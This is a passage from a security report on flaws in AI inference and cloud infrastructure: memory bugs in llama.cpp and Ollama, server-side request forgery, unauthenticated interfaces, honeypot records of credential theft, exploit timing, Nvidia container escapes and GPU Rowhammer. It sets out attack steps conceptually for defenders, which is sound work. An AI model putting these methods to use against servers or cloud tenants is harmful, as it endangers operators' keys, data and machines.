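Unlike a pickle attack, which uses a feature that works as intended, a memory error comes from a mistake in the program, usually a missing or faulty check on where it reads or writes. Suppose a program reserves a stretch of memory, called a buffer, that starts at address *b* and is *L* bytes long. Writing *n* bytes starting at address *p* is safe only if *p* ≥ *b* and *p* + *n* ≤ *b* + *L*. Many programming languages check this automatically, but C and C++, which developers often choose for speed, generally leave it to the programmer.

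llama.cpp is a widely used C/C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers and private servers. An optional component, the RPC server, lets one machine use the processors of others. (RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request for another computer to carry out an operation.) A client connects to it and sends commands to store, copy and multiply tensors, which are tables of numbers.

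CVE-2026-137567, which became public in November 2026, is a flaw in the command that copies one tensor onto another. The client supplies the destination's address in the server's memory. The server normally checks that this address is inside the right buffer, but it skipped the check if the destination tensor had zero elements. This exception probably looked harmless to whoever wrote it, because an empty tensor takes up no space, but the server still copied the data to whatever address the attacker supplied.

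ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) adds that another command reveals the buffers' starting addresses, so the attacker doesn't have to guess them. An attacker who overwrites nearby memory can crash the server or possibly control what it runs next. The RPC server has no login, so anyone who can connect to its port can attack it.

The developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November, two days before the disclosure. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, stresses that people who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started the RPC server are not affected. No attack had been reported by 27 November. Faisal also notes that this was the RPC server's third critical flaw in about five weeks, which is more worrying for people who use it.

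An earlier case suggests why these flaws recur. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), a previous fix to the code that rebuilds tensors from network messages rejected a missing buffer but left two other fields unchecked. The project's issue tracker automatically closed a report about those fields because nobody had responded. Flaws also occur outside this component. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) covers ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities that researchers presented at the DEF CON security conference in August.

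Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models on one's own computer, had a flaw that let attackers read memory instead of writing to it. It involved model files in the GGUF format. As OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes it, the leak happened in three stages:

1. The attacker uploaded a GGUF file whose description gave a tensor's position and size, but the actual file was shorter than the description implied.
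2. The attacker asked Ollama to quantize the model, which means storing its numbers with less precision to save space. Ollama used the stated size, read past the end of the file's data in memory, and wrote whatever it found into the new model.
3. The attacker told Ollama to upload this new model to a server under the attacker's control.

The extra data could include environment variables, keys to other services, system prompts and the conversations of people using the server at the time. Ollama did not compare the stated position and size with the file's length. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

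Ollama is written in Go, which normally checks memory limits automatically. Its GGUF parser bypassed these checks by using Go's `unsafe` package, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36799* (2026). A safer language therefore reduces this kind of error only where programmers leave its protections on. Safer file formats also give only partial protection, since a false number in a GGUF file was enough to expose users' data.

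*Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from Cyera, the company that found the flaw, describes an attack that needed no password and only three requests to Ollama's interface. The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 (critical), while OSV, which uses a different version of CVSS, gives it 8.8 (high). An operator who repairs only critical flaws could therefore ignore this one if they relied on OSV.

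### Servers that connect to an attacker's address

A firewall can stop outsiders from connecting to a company's internal machines, but an inference server behind that firewall can usually reach those machines. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address and gets the server to connect to it.

Inference servers often have good reason to accept web addresses from users. For example, an app may ask a model about a picture by sending the picture's address, and the server then downloads the picture. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, an attacker can submit the address of an internal database or, on a rented cloud machine, the provider's metadata service, which may give temporary credentials to programs on that machine. The server has to check the destination each time it connects, not just the text of the original address, because a public web page can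 redirect it to a private one.

Hammouchi and Lenzini describe an older flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2024-6587, that let the sender of a request choose the address to which the program forwarded it. The program attached the company's key for the model provider to the forwarded request, so attackers who gave the address of their own server would receive the key and could then use the paid service at the company's expense.

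LMDeploy, another framework for serving language models, had a flaw in how it connected to other machines and unpickled their messages. It can divide its work between machines that tell each other when they no longer need a piece of cached data. To set this up, a web request tells one machine the address of its peer. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026), published in August, explains that the sender of the request could choose any address. LMDeploy connected to that address and unpickled whatever came back before checking whether it was the expected kind of message.

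LMDeploy made the ZeroMQ connection to the attacker, so blocking incoming connections to its ZeroMQ port would not have stopped this attack. The attacker only had to reach the web interface and listen for the connection. The flaw affected versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

The developers switched these messages to JSON and now check each against the expected structure before using it. The analysis *CVE-2026-76850* points out that a login on the ZeroMQ socket would not have been enough, because LMDeploy would have authenticated to whatever machine the request named. Using JSON stops a peer's message from running code but doesn't in itself restrict which addresses a request can name, so operators should still limit the server's outgoing connections to the machines it needs.

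### Management interfaces without a login

Some interfaces let a stranger take control even when the code has no errors. Developers use Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, for both training and inference. Ray has a dashboard and an interface for managing the cluster. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that Ray's documentation describes the dashboard as unauthenticated by design and assumes that a firewall protects the cluster.

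Ray is designed to run programs that its users submit, so anyone who can submit one has remote code execution without needing a malformed message or a hidden function call. In a campaign that Oligo named ShadowRay, attackers submitted programs to exposed clusters and used the victims' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

Ollama's interface lets callers create models and upload them elsewhere without logging in, though it can't run an arbitrary program. The memory leak depended on both of these functions. Ollama listens on localhost by default. For shared use, its documentation gives the setting 0.0.0.0, which opens the same functions to anyone who can reach the machine. An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-37032, was a path traversal, in which a crafted file path leads a program outside the folder it should stay in. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that the 0.0.0.0 setting made it possible to exploit this flaw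 remotely, with root privileges.

Administrative features can also let a caller run programs on the server, as Ray's job system does. LiteLLM has a feature that tests a connection to an outside tool, and in vulnerable versions the test starts a program that the caller names. Three sources sent Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy a program that collects cloud credentials, but the decoy only stored the requests and did not run it.

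A login can also fail to protect an interface. GPUStack, which manages groups of GPUs, gave administrator rights to anyone when it ran on the same machine as a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them to a server, according to Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026). This probably happened because GPUStack let requests from its own machine skip the login, and the proxy made every outside request look local. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw among those attackers are known to have exploited. Suriq advises operators to install version 2.2.2, cancel any unfamiliar keys and replace their cloud credentials, since the update alone won't remove an intruder who has already created a key.

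### Can operators supply the trusted network?

Developers of inference software often assume that only trusted people and programs can reach its internal ports. There is a reasonable case for this, since the parts of a server exchange messages constantly and every extra check takes time. Someone who runs Ollama alone on a laptop gains little from a login. In a data centre, the operator knows which machines should connect to each other and the software's developers do not, so a firewall seems the right place to enforce those limits.

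The developers of llama.cpp are also open about its limits. In the RPC server's documentation, included in llama.cpp's source code, they call the server "fragile and insecure" and tell people never to run it on an open network. Gerganov (2025), in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, extended the project's security policy to advise against using either the RPC server or llama-server, its ordinary web server, on untrusted networks. An operator who ignores such a plain warning bears much of the responsibility for the consequences.

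Speed is the weaker part of the argument. It may justify leaving a link unencrypted, but it doesn't justify skipping authentication, because a program can check a key once, when a connection opens, instead of once for every token. Speed also doesn't explain most uses of pickle. The LMDeploy messages only told another machine that it could free some cached data, and the developers replaced pickle with JSON there. Meta, Modular and LMCache's developers also moved to plain data formats. These projects probably chose pickle because it was easy to program with.

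Leaving isolation to the operator works only if the operator can provide it, and several projects made this difficult or impossible:

- vLLM had a setting that should have restricted one of its cache connections to a private address. It relied on a PyTorch component called TCPStore, which listened on every interface regardless. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that PyTorch's developers considered this behaviour intentional. vLLM's developers later added a workaround.
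- vLLM's support for Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between machines, opened its sockets on every interface and had no setting to restrict them, according to Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*.
- LightLLM, another inference server, refused to listen on localhost at all in the mode that separates prefill from decode. The endpoints it exposed used pickle, as CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes.

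A firewall outside the server could still have blocked strangers in these cases, but an operator who followed vLLM's documentation and entered a private address had good reason to think the port was closed.

Official examples can also undermine the warnings. SGLang's code listens on localhost by default, but Antiproof found that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide used 0.0.0.0. LMCache had the same mismatch between its default and its Kubernetes example. People setting up unfamiliar software tend to copy a working example, so the example matters at least as much as the default. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that exposed servers are a predictable result of this design, and the evidence supports that explanation better than it supports operator carelessness.

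Even a well-configured private network may contain an intruder. Faisal points out that an attacker with access to any machine on the network can connect directly to llama.cpp's RPC port. Malware from the compromised LiteLLM package or a forged request through a public interface could give an attacker that access. A network that includes laptops, test machines and public web servers is too large to count as trusted.

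Developers could allow requests from the same machine without a key, but require one when an operator makes the server reachable from other machines. Jupyter, a program for writing and running Python in a web browser, asks for a secret token by default, even though, like Ray, it is designed to run users' code. A similar key would have kept strangers away from Ray's dashboard and Ollama's upload function. It would have protected vLLM's request parser less, since someone with a valid key could still send a malicious request.

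## Exposure, exploitation and repair of framework flaws

Missing authentication does far more harm on an internet-facing server than on one behind a firewall. Three groups have counted the AI services exposed to the internet, and their totals range from about 37,000 to 320,000.

### How many AI services face the internet

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of exposed services in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected machines, for the usual port numbers, page titles and response headers of 15 frameworks. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, including 155,423 running Ollama. Just over 40% of the services (129,811) used plain HTTP, which lets anyone on the network path read the prompts and answers.

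A service can appear in FOFA without being open to strangers, so the researchers sent requests without a login to a sample from each of 13 frameworks. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 responded, compared with 10 of 362 for vLLM and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. If those rates hold for the full counts, about 133,000 services would have responded, and 94% of them would have been running Ollama. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about Ollama than about AI servers in general.

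The total probably also includes duplicates and mistakes. One domain accounted for 6,206 services on two IP addresses. Hou and colleagues think operators were reusing ready-made installations, but two decoys imitating many services would look similar. The researchers also identified Jan, a chat program, partly by searching page titles for its name. Such a short word could easily match unrelated pages, which may be why only 5 of the 380 sampled Jan services responded.

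SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys, an internet-scanning company, that counted only Ollama hosts and found 175,108 different ones over 293 days. This running total is larger than the number online on any one day. About 23,000 hosts kept reappearing and accounted for most of the observations, while 36% appeared only once. More than half of the hosts were on telecom networks, which include home broadband. Home connections often change address, so the project may have counted some computers several times.

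*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) gives a third figure, reporting that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login gate. The other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers, because a program can show its front page to anyone and still require a password or key for everything behind it. Many of the Open WebUI services in the 2025 sample probably did this.

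| Source | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Services of 15 frameworks listed in FOFA | Up to 20 April 2025 | 320,102 |
| SentinelLABS | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 293 days of scans | 175,108 |
| Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini | Exposed AI endpoints | Published September 2026 | 36,769 |

The three totals were produced by different methods, so their decline is not evidence that exposure fell. The 23,000 persistent Ollama hosts are probably the best guide to lasting exposure, because an attacker can find them again. None of the three totals counts vulnerable servers, which would also require knowing each server's version and settings.

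### What attackers do with an exposed server

Most strangers who contact an exposed server only want to find out what it runs. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, sending harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 70 model endpoints. GreyNoise believes the senders were looking for badly configured proxies that would pass their requests to a commercial model at the owner's expense. Both addresses had a long history of exploiting other flaws, so it judges that professional attackers were responsible. It thinks security researchers probably ran the other main campaign, which tried to make servers connect to outside addresses.

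Zenity Labs saw similar behaviour on its decoys between February and June 2026. About 60,000 requests from 235 addresses mostly contained short messages, such as "hi" or "ping", to check whether a model would answer. One source sent about 23,000 requests to 31 models through a LiteLLM decoy and tried 40 keys, including LiteLLM's default key. These requests would have given the sender free use of any server that had kept the default key, without exploiting a software flaw.

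Hammouchi and Lenzini wanted their decoy, InferD, to record more serious attacks without becoming dangerous itself. A real model would have been expensive to run, and attackers could have misused it. InferD instead answers every request with a prepared response and never runs submitted programs. The operating system also blocks any new outbound connection from the decoy. The design's weakness is that anyone can discover there is no model by asking a question with a checkable answer.

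In eight weeks between May and July 2026, InferD received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one. The credential-collecting program arrived in 601 requests from just three addresses, through LiteLLM's feature for testing outside tools. On a real server, it would have worked roughly like this:

1. It reads the environment variables of every running process, starting with LiteLLM, and then LiteLLM's configuration file.
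2. It looks for any text in the format of a known key, whatever name the owner gave it.
3. It asks the cloud provider's metadata service for temporary credentials and uses them to open the owner's password stores.
4. It returns everything it has found in the reply to the original request, disguised as the description of a tool.

Because of the last step, the stolen keys leave through a connection the server has already accepted. Someone watching only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft, although they might notice the requests to the metadata service. A larger version of the program arrived three days after the first and added support for Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, so somebody was actively developing it. Three addresses are far too few to establish how common the program is.

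Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* supports the finding with a separate set of decoys. Attackers used the same LiteLLM feature to install a cryptocurrency miner and also returned their output in a tool description. Some then read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, which requires knowledge of LiteLLM's internals.

Decoys can only record what attackers try. Microsoft (2026) investigated three real intrusions, which show how far they get:

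- **LiteLLM.** The attackers copied the keys from the program's environment, including the password to its database. They used this to download stored keys from the database, installed a miner, removed miners belonging to rival attackers and added a key of their own so that they could return.
- **RAGFlow**, which finds documents for a model to use in its answers. The attackers changed the program's start-up code so that it sent them any model provider's key that an administrator entered later. They did not install a miner.
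- **Kestra**, which automates sequences of tasks. The attackers created a task of their own, read the settings of other containers on the same machine and installed a miner.

In the RAGFlow case, an owner who replaced the stolen keys before removing the altered code would have given the attackers the new keys too.

Cryptocurrency mining is the oldest of these aims. It dates back to the ShadowRay attacks on Ray clusters, which Oligo described in 2024 as the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. In many newer cases, especially those involving LiteLLM, the keys are probably worth more to attackers than the computing power.

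### From disclosure to attack

Before the flaw in its internal messages, LMDeploy had a server-side request forgery flaw (CVE-2026-33626) that let an attacker submit an internal address in place of an image's address. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack on one of its decoys came 12 hours and 31 minutes after disclosure, which other accounts round to 13 hours. The interval depends on which publication one counts as the disclosure.

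| Time in April 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time until the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | The advisory appears on LMDeploy's own GitHub page | 84 h 26 min |
| 20 April, 21:16 | The US National Vulnerability Database creates an entry | 30 h 19 min |
| 21 April, 15:04 | The advisory appears in GitHub's main list | 12 h 31 min |
| 22 April, 03:35 | An attacker sends the first request to the decoy | – |

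Sysdig counts from the main list because people can't easily search the advisories on individual projects' pages. An attacker who was already watching LMDeploy's page had three and a half days. Earlier attacks may also have happened elsewhere, since Sysdig set up this decoy only after the advisory was published.

The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, asking for cloud credentials, checking the machine for databases, testing whether it could reach an outside address, and trying a management command that disconnects LMDeploy's machines from each other. No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and parameter and described the missing check.

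Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, had a flaw that let anyone run Python code on the server with a single request and no login. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the disclosure to 17 March. According to SC Media, Sysdig's decoys received the first exploit attempts at 16:04 UTC the next day, when four IP addresses sent identical payloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* adds that the attackers worked only from the advisory.

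Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes hundreds of attempted attacks on Zenity Labs' decoys on the day LiteLLM's developers patched a critical flaw. A patch to open-source software can reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new code. Wiz found that attackers often exploit a flaw before it has a CVE identifier.

The companies reporting these cases sell protection against such attacks and have a reason to publicise the fastest ones, so 12 or 20 hours may not be typical. An attempt on a decoy is also not a successful break-in. Still, an attacker tried to exploit LMDeploy, a fairly small project, within days. Monthly updates would have been too late in all three cases.

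### Why one disclosure endangers other projects

Attackers can also learn from an advisory what to look for in similar software. Two projects can share a flaw because one copied the other's code, as in ShadowMQ. Developers who build the same feature independently also often make the same mistake, a pattern Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*.

They collected 688 GitHub repositories of AI infrastructure software and 251 vulnerabilities that had become public since January 2024. For 232 of these, the disclosure explained how an attacker could trigger the flaw. The researchers grouped them by the kind of feature affected and the kind of mistake. Four patterns stood out across projects:

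| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Fetching an address that the attacker supplies | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

Together these make up 49 of the 232, or about a fifth. Fetching an address supplied by an attacker ranks third by number but affects the most projects, probably because so many AI programs download pictures, documents or models for their users. All 251 vulnerabilities came from only 18 projects. Hundreds of other projects probably have such flaws too, but few people are likely to have examined them.

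A flaw can recur without copied code, as it did in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for further training existing models. In LLaMA-Factory, a user could enter the location of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model. The program passed this location to PyTorch's loading function, which unpickled the file without restrictions (CVE-2025-53002). An attacker could therefore enter the location of a malicious file, and unpickling it would run the attacker's code on the server.

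The web page in ms-swift offers the same feature, but it puts the adapter's location into a command that starts a separate program, which then loads the adapter in the same unsafe way. A conventional analysis tool that follows function calls from the web page to the loading function would stop at the command. Searching for LLaMA-Factory's code would also miss the flaw, because the two projects wrote this part differently.

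### AI searches for flaws

Dong and colleagues found the ms-swift flaw with InfraScope, a system of three AI agents that starts from a known vulnerability and looks for similar ones in a new project. The first agent describes how the known flaw works and maps the parts of the new project. The second inspects the most similar parts, then the code that calls them or that they call. The third tries to confirm each suspected flaw, where possible by attacking a copy of the program in an isolated container.

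In a test with eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 candidate flaws, and the researchers judged 24 of them to be real. Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same known vulnerabilities, found 25 real flaws but also made 39 false reports and used more than seven times as much text. InfraScope's main advantage is therefore that people have far fewer false reports to check.

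Both systems missed most of the flaws. InfraScope missed 45 of the flaws that the researchers confirmed from all the tools' findings, and there may have been others that no tool found. Many of the misses came from a limit on how long it could search each project. When the researchers let it continue, it found some of them, at about three times the cost. Counting a later test on the agent program OpenClaw, the researchers report more than 20 new vulnerabilities, of which developers had acknowledged 11. Most of InfraScope's seven false alarms involved features that were supposed to run code, or files that only the operator could choose. As with Ray, whether something is a flaw can depend on who the developers expect to use the software.

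Small projects can afford this kind of search. Mapping all 20 projects cost about $0.63, although inspecting and testing them cost more. InfraScope ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, and Dong and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. They cite Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that AI can now search whole codebases, and argue that developers need to check related projects before attackers do.

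Attackers can use these methods just as easily, and if they run the models on their own hardware, no AI company will see what they are doing. They also have less work to do, because they need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders must check every report, write a fix, release it and wait for operators to install it. AI therefore helps defenders most before a flaw is disclosed, while they still have time for these steps. Someone who finds a flaw could first search similar projects for it, warn their developers privately, and publish only when the fixes are ready.

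There is less evidence that AI explains the speed of recent attacks. Sysdig argues that a language model can write an exploit when given a detailed advisory as a prompt. This is plausible, but the LMDeploy attacker didn't need that help, because the attack only involved entering a different address. Microsoft noticed that some of the programs in its three cases had tidy structure, explanatory comments and careful error handling, which are common in AI-written code, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote them. Removing details from advisories would do little good while the repaired code is public, and it would make the flaw harder for defenders to understand.

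### Patches that arrive late or don't work

A quick response is only possible if there is a working patch. For Langflow there was none for four weeks:

- **17 March 2026:** the flaw becomes public.
- **18 March:** attacks begin.
- **25 March:** CISA adds it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gives US federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026).
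- **26 March:** Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, show that version 1.8.2, which public sources describe as fixed, is still vulnerable.
- **14 April:** version 1.9.0, which does fix the flaw, appears on PyPI, according to the security company Penligent.

So the federal deadline passed six days before the working version reached PyPI. An agency that promptly installed 1.8.2 might have believed it was safe even though attackers could still run code on its server.

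Scanning tools typically identify a program and its version, then look these up in a database of known flaws, so a scanner that relied on the original information would have passed version 1.8.2. Engelberg and Ouzan found the error by running a public exploit against both the PyPI package and the official Docker image, and GitHub corrected its database after they reported it. Testing for the flaw directly is more reliable than checking the version, but it can damage a working system, so it is best done on a copy.

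An outside scan can find a forgotten server, but it may not show which version the server is running. In the sample by Hou and colleagues, only 9 of 384 Ollama services returned their version when queried. The owner may therefore have to log in to find out whether the server needs an update.

Until a working patch is available, the safest response is to take the server off the internet or put a login in front of it. Operators can also limit the damage from particular attacks. Amazon's newer metadata service, for example, gives credentials only to a program that has first obtained a token through a different type of request. The LMDeploy flaw let an attacker fetch an address but not send that type of request, so Sysdig recommends turning off the older service. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections would also have hindered the attack, and would stop many cryptocurrency miners from contacting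 the attackers who run them.

Monitoring can catch some intrusions that these measures miss. Wiz and Microsoft both recommend an alert when an AI server unexpectedly starts a command shell, which few model servers normally need to do. The alert is less useful for programs like Ray and Kestra, whose purpose is to run other people's tasks. Operators of these programs have to check what each task does, such as whether it reads another container's keys or connects to a mining service.

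## Cloud side: customers who share the same machines

Any customer who rents accelerators from a cloud provider may be an attacker who has paid for access. Giving each customer a separate machine would be the simplest protection, but accelerators are expensive, and one customer alone often leaves them idle. Many providers therefore put several customers on the same machine, and sometimes on the same chip.

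### How providers divide machines and accelerators

A container is a set of programs with its own files and a restricted view of the machine. All the containers on a machine share its kernel (the core of the operating system) and its accelerator driver, so a flaw in either can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it part of the real hardware. An attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor to break out of a virtual machine, and the hypervisor is a smaller target.

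Providers can divide a GPU in several ways, however they divide the rest of the machine. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. *GPUHammer* (2025), a paper on attacks through GPU memory, gives a default turn of 250 milliseconds and notes that a program's data can stay in memory during other programs' turns. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs programs from different users at the same time. Its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the GPU's memory in hardware.

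| Arrangement | What customers share | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the driver | Programs can't see or change what is outside the container |
| Virtual machine | The physical machine | The same, even if the customer controls the kernel inside |
| Time-slicing or MPS | The whole accelerator | Programs can't address each other's memory |
| MIG | The chip, but not the same section of memory | Customers' data is physically apart |
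| Whole accelerator for one customer | Only the rest of the machine | No other customer's programs run on the chip |

Time-slicing and MPS rely on page tables to keep customers' data separate. Each program uses its own addresses, which a page table translates into real locations in GPU memory. No entry in a program's page table leads to another customer's data, so the program can't reach that data unless someone alters the table.

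None of these arrangements guarantees that timing is hidden. A customer may still notice that a shared service responds faster or more slowly because of what someone else is doing.

### Escapes through Nvidia's container toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets the programs in a container use the host machine's GPUs and drivers. It has to work on both sides of the boundary, which makes it an attractive target. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 that gave a customer root access to the host:

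1. The customer supplies a container image, which includes environment variables as well as programs.
2. While the container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with root privileges.
3. The helper inherited the image's environment variables. Linux has a variable that makes a program load an extra file of code before doing anything else.
4. The helper was working inside the container's file system at that moment, so it could load a file that the customer had put there. The customer's code then ran on the host.

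The attacker needs to put their own image on the machine, which many managed AI services allow any customer to do. The machine doesn't have to face the internet. With root access, the attacker could read or change the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7. Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, two months after Wiz reported the problem at a hacking contest.

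Wiz had disclosed another container escape in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. While reviewing the patch for it, Trend Micro found that a crafted container could still reach the host's files. The cause was a time-of-check to time-of-use race condition, in which a program checks something, such as a file, and an attacker swaps it before the program uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a flaw of the same type, with a score of 8.5, in versions up to 1.19.0. Version 1.19.1 fixes it. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that a researcher from IBM broke into the toolkit with a single bug and won $50,000, almost seven weeks before that flaw became public. It may have been the same bug, but Childs doesn't identify it.

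There is little sign that criminals have used these flaws. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), CISA marked exploitation of the 2025 flaw as "none", and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) has the same entry for its successor. But both assessments were made within a few days of disclosure, which is too early to be reassuring.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that a service with many customers needs at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. The toolkit's record supports this. Every version has to run with root privileges while handling material from an untrusted container, so more mistakes of this kind are likely.

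### The NHN Cloud breach and the virtual-machine boundary

Attackers have reached the hypervisor, the software layer beneath customers' virtual machines, in at least one commercial AI data centre. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, published a notice on 6 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into a container. NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some hypervisors, and customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system.

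Sina's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on the notice, dates the first intrusion attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. By 7 December, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data or named the flaw. Nvidia had disclosed five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) notes that it is not publicly known whether the attacker used any of them.

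NHN Cloud also hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies suggests a plausible route through a driver, which runs with high privileges on the host, so a flaw in it could let a program escape its container. The attacker may instead have used a management tool. ThreatRoundup mentions that NHN Cloud disabled the interface of a compromised one, and an attacker who controls such a tool may not need to break through any isolation boundary.

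The isolation between a virtual machine and its host can fail even when no accelerator is involved. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory. The attack worked in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud hosting company, but code ran on the host only in laboratory tests. The attacker must be able to run programs inside a virtual machine, as any paying customer can.

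### Data left in accelerator memory

A customer may also find data that an earlier program left behind. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a vulnerability involving local memory, a small, fast area where a GPU keeps the numbers it is working on. Some GPUs did not clear this area between programs, so an attacker could run a program that copied out whatever was there.

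On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran part of a model. For one question to a language model with 7 billion weights, this added up to about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the answer. The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim but needed no special privileges.

The flaw affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Apple fixed it in its newer chips, Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory between programs. Nvidia's GPUs were not affected, so the danger was probably greater for phones and personal computers than for large AI clouds. The attack was demonstrated in a laboratory. The fix is simple in principle, since the driver or hardware can erase the memory before the next program starts.

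### Bit flips from repeated memory access

An attacker can change data in GPU memory without having permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in rows of cells. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak, and eventually a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This attack, called Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

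The memory chip has two protections. It renews every charge at regular intervals, and it tracks rows that a program reads unusually often and renews their neighbours early. *GPUHammer* determined the limits of both on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. The chip renewed all its rows every 23 milliseconds and could track at most 16 rows in each bank, or block of rows. The attack therefore read up to 24 rows in turn, so that some went untracked. It could fit about 393,000 reads into the 23 milliseconds, or about 16,000 per row, and the weakest cell found needed about 12,300 reads to flip. The margin was narrow, and the attack flipped only eight bits in four banks.

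One bit can be enough. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

value = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

The exponent *e* has five bits, and the highest is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The error then spreads through the rest of the calculation. In the worst cases in *GPUHammer*, one flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. Of the four flips tested, two did damage on this scale and two landed in the fraction, where they had almost no effect. The attackers moved the victim's data at random between attempts and needed about eight attempts on average to ruin a model.

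This attack only works if the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. The attacker must also get the victim's weights into the vulnerable piece of memory, which the researchers did by freeing it just before the victim requested memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked the GPU's page tables instead. They flipped a bit in one of their own page-table entries so that it pointed to another page table, which they could then edit. This gave them access to all of the GPU's memory. They read another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, and reduced a model's accuracy to zero by changing one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library. They also gained root access to the host even though it had its IOMMU on, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach.

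| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root access to the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000–377,000 | Root access despite error correction |

The flip rates in the table are for cards with error correction (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the card can repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, according to *GPUHammer*. Some providers evidently prefer to avoid this overhead. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two that rented out vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

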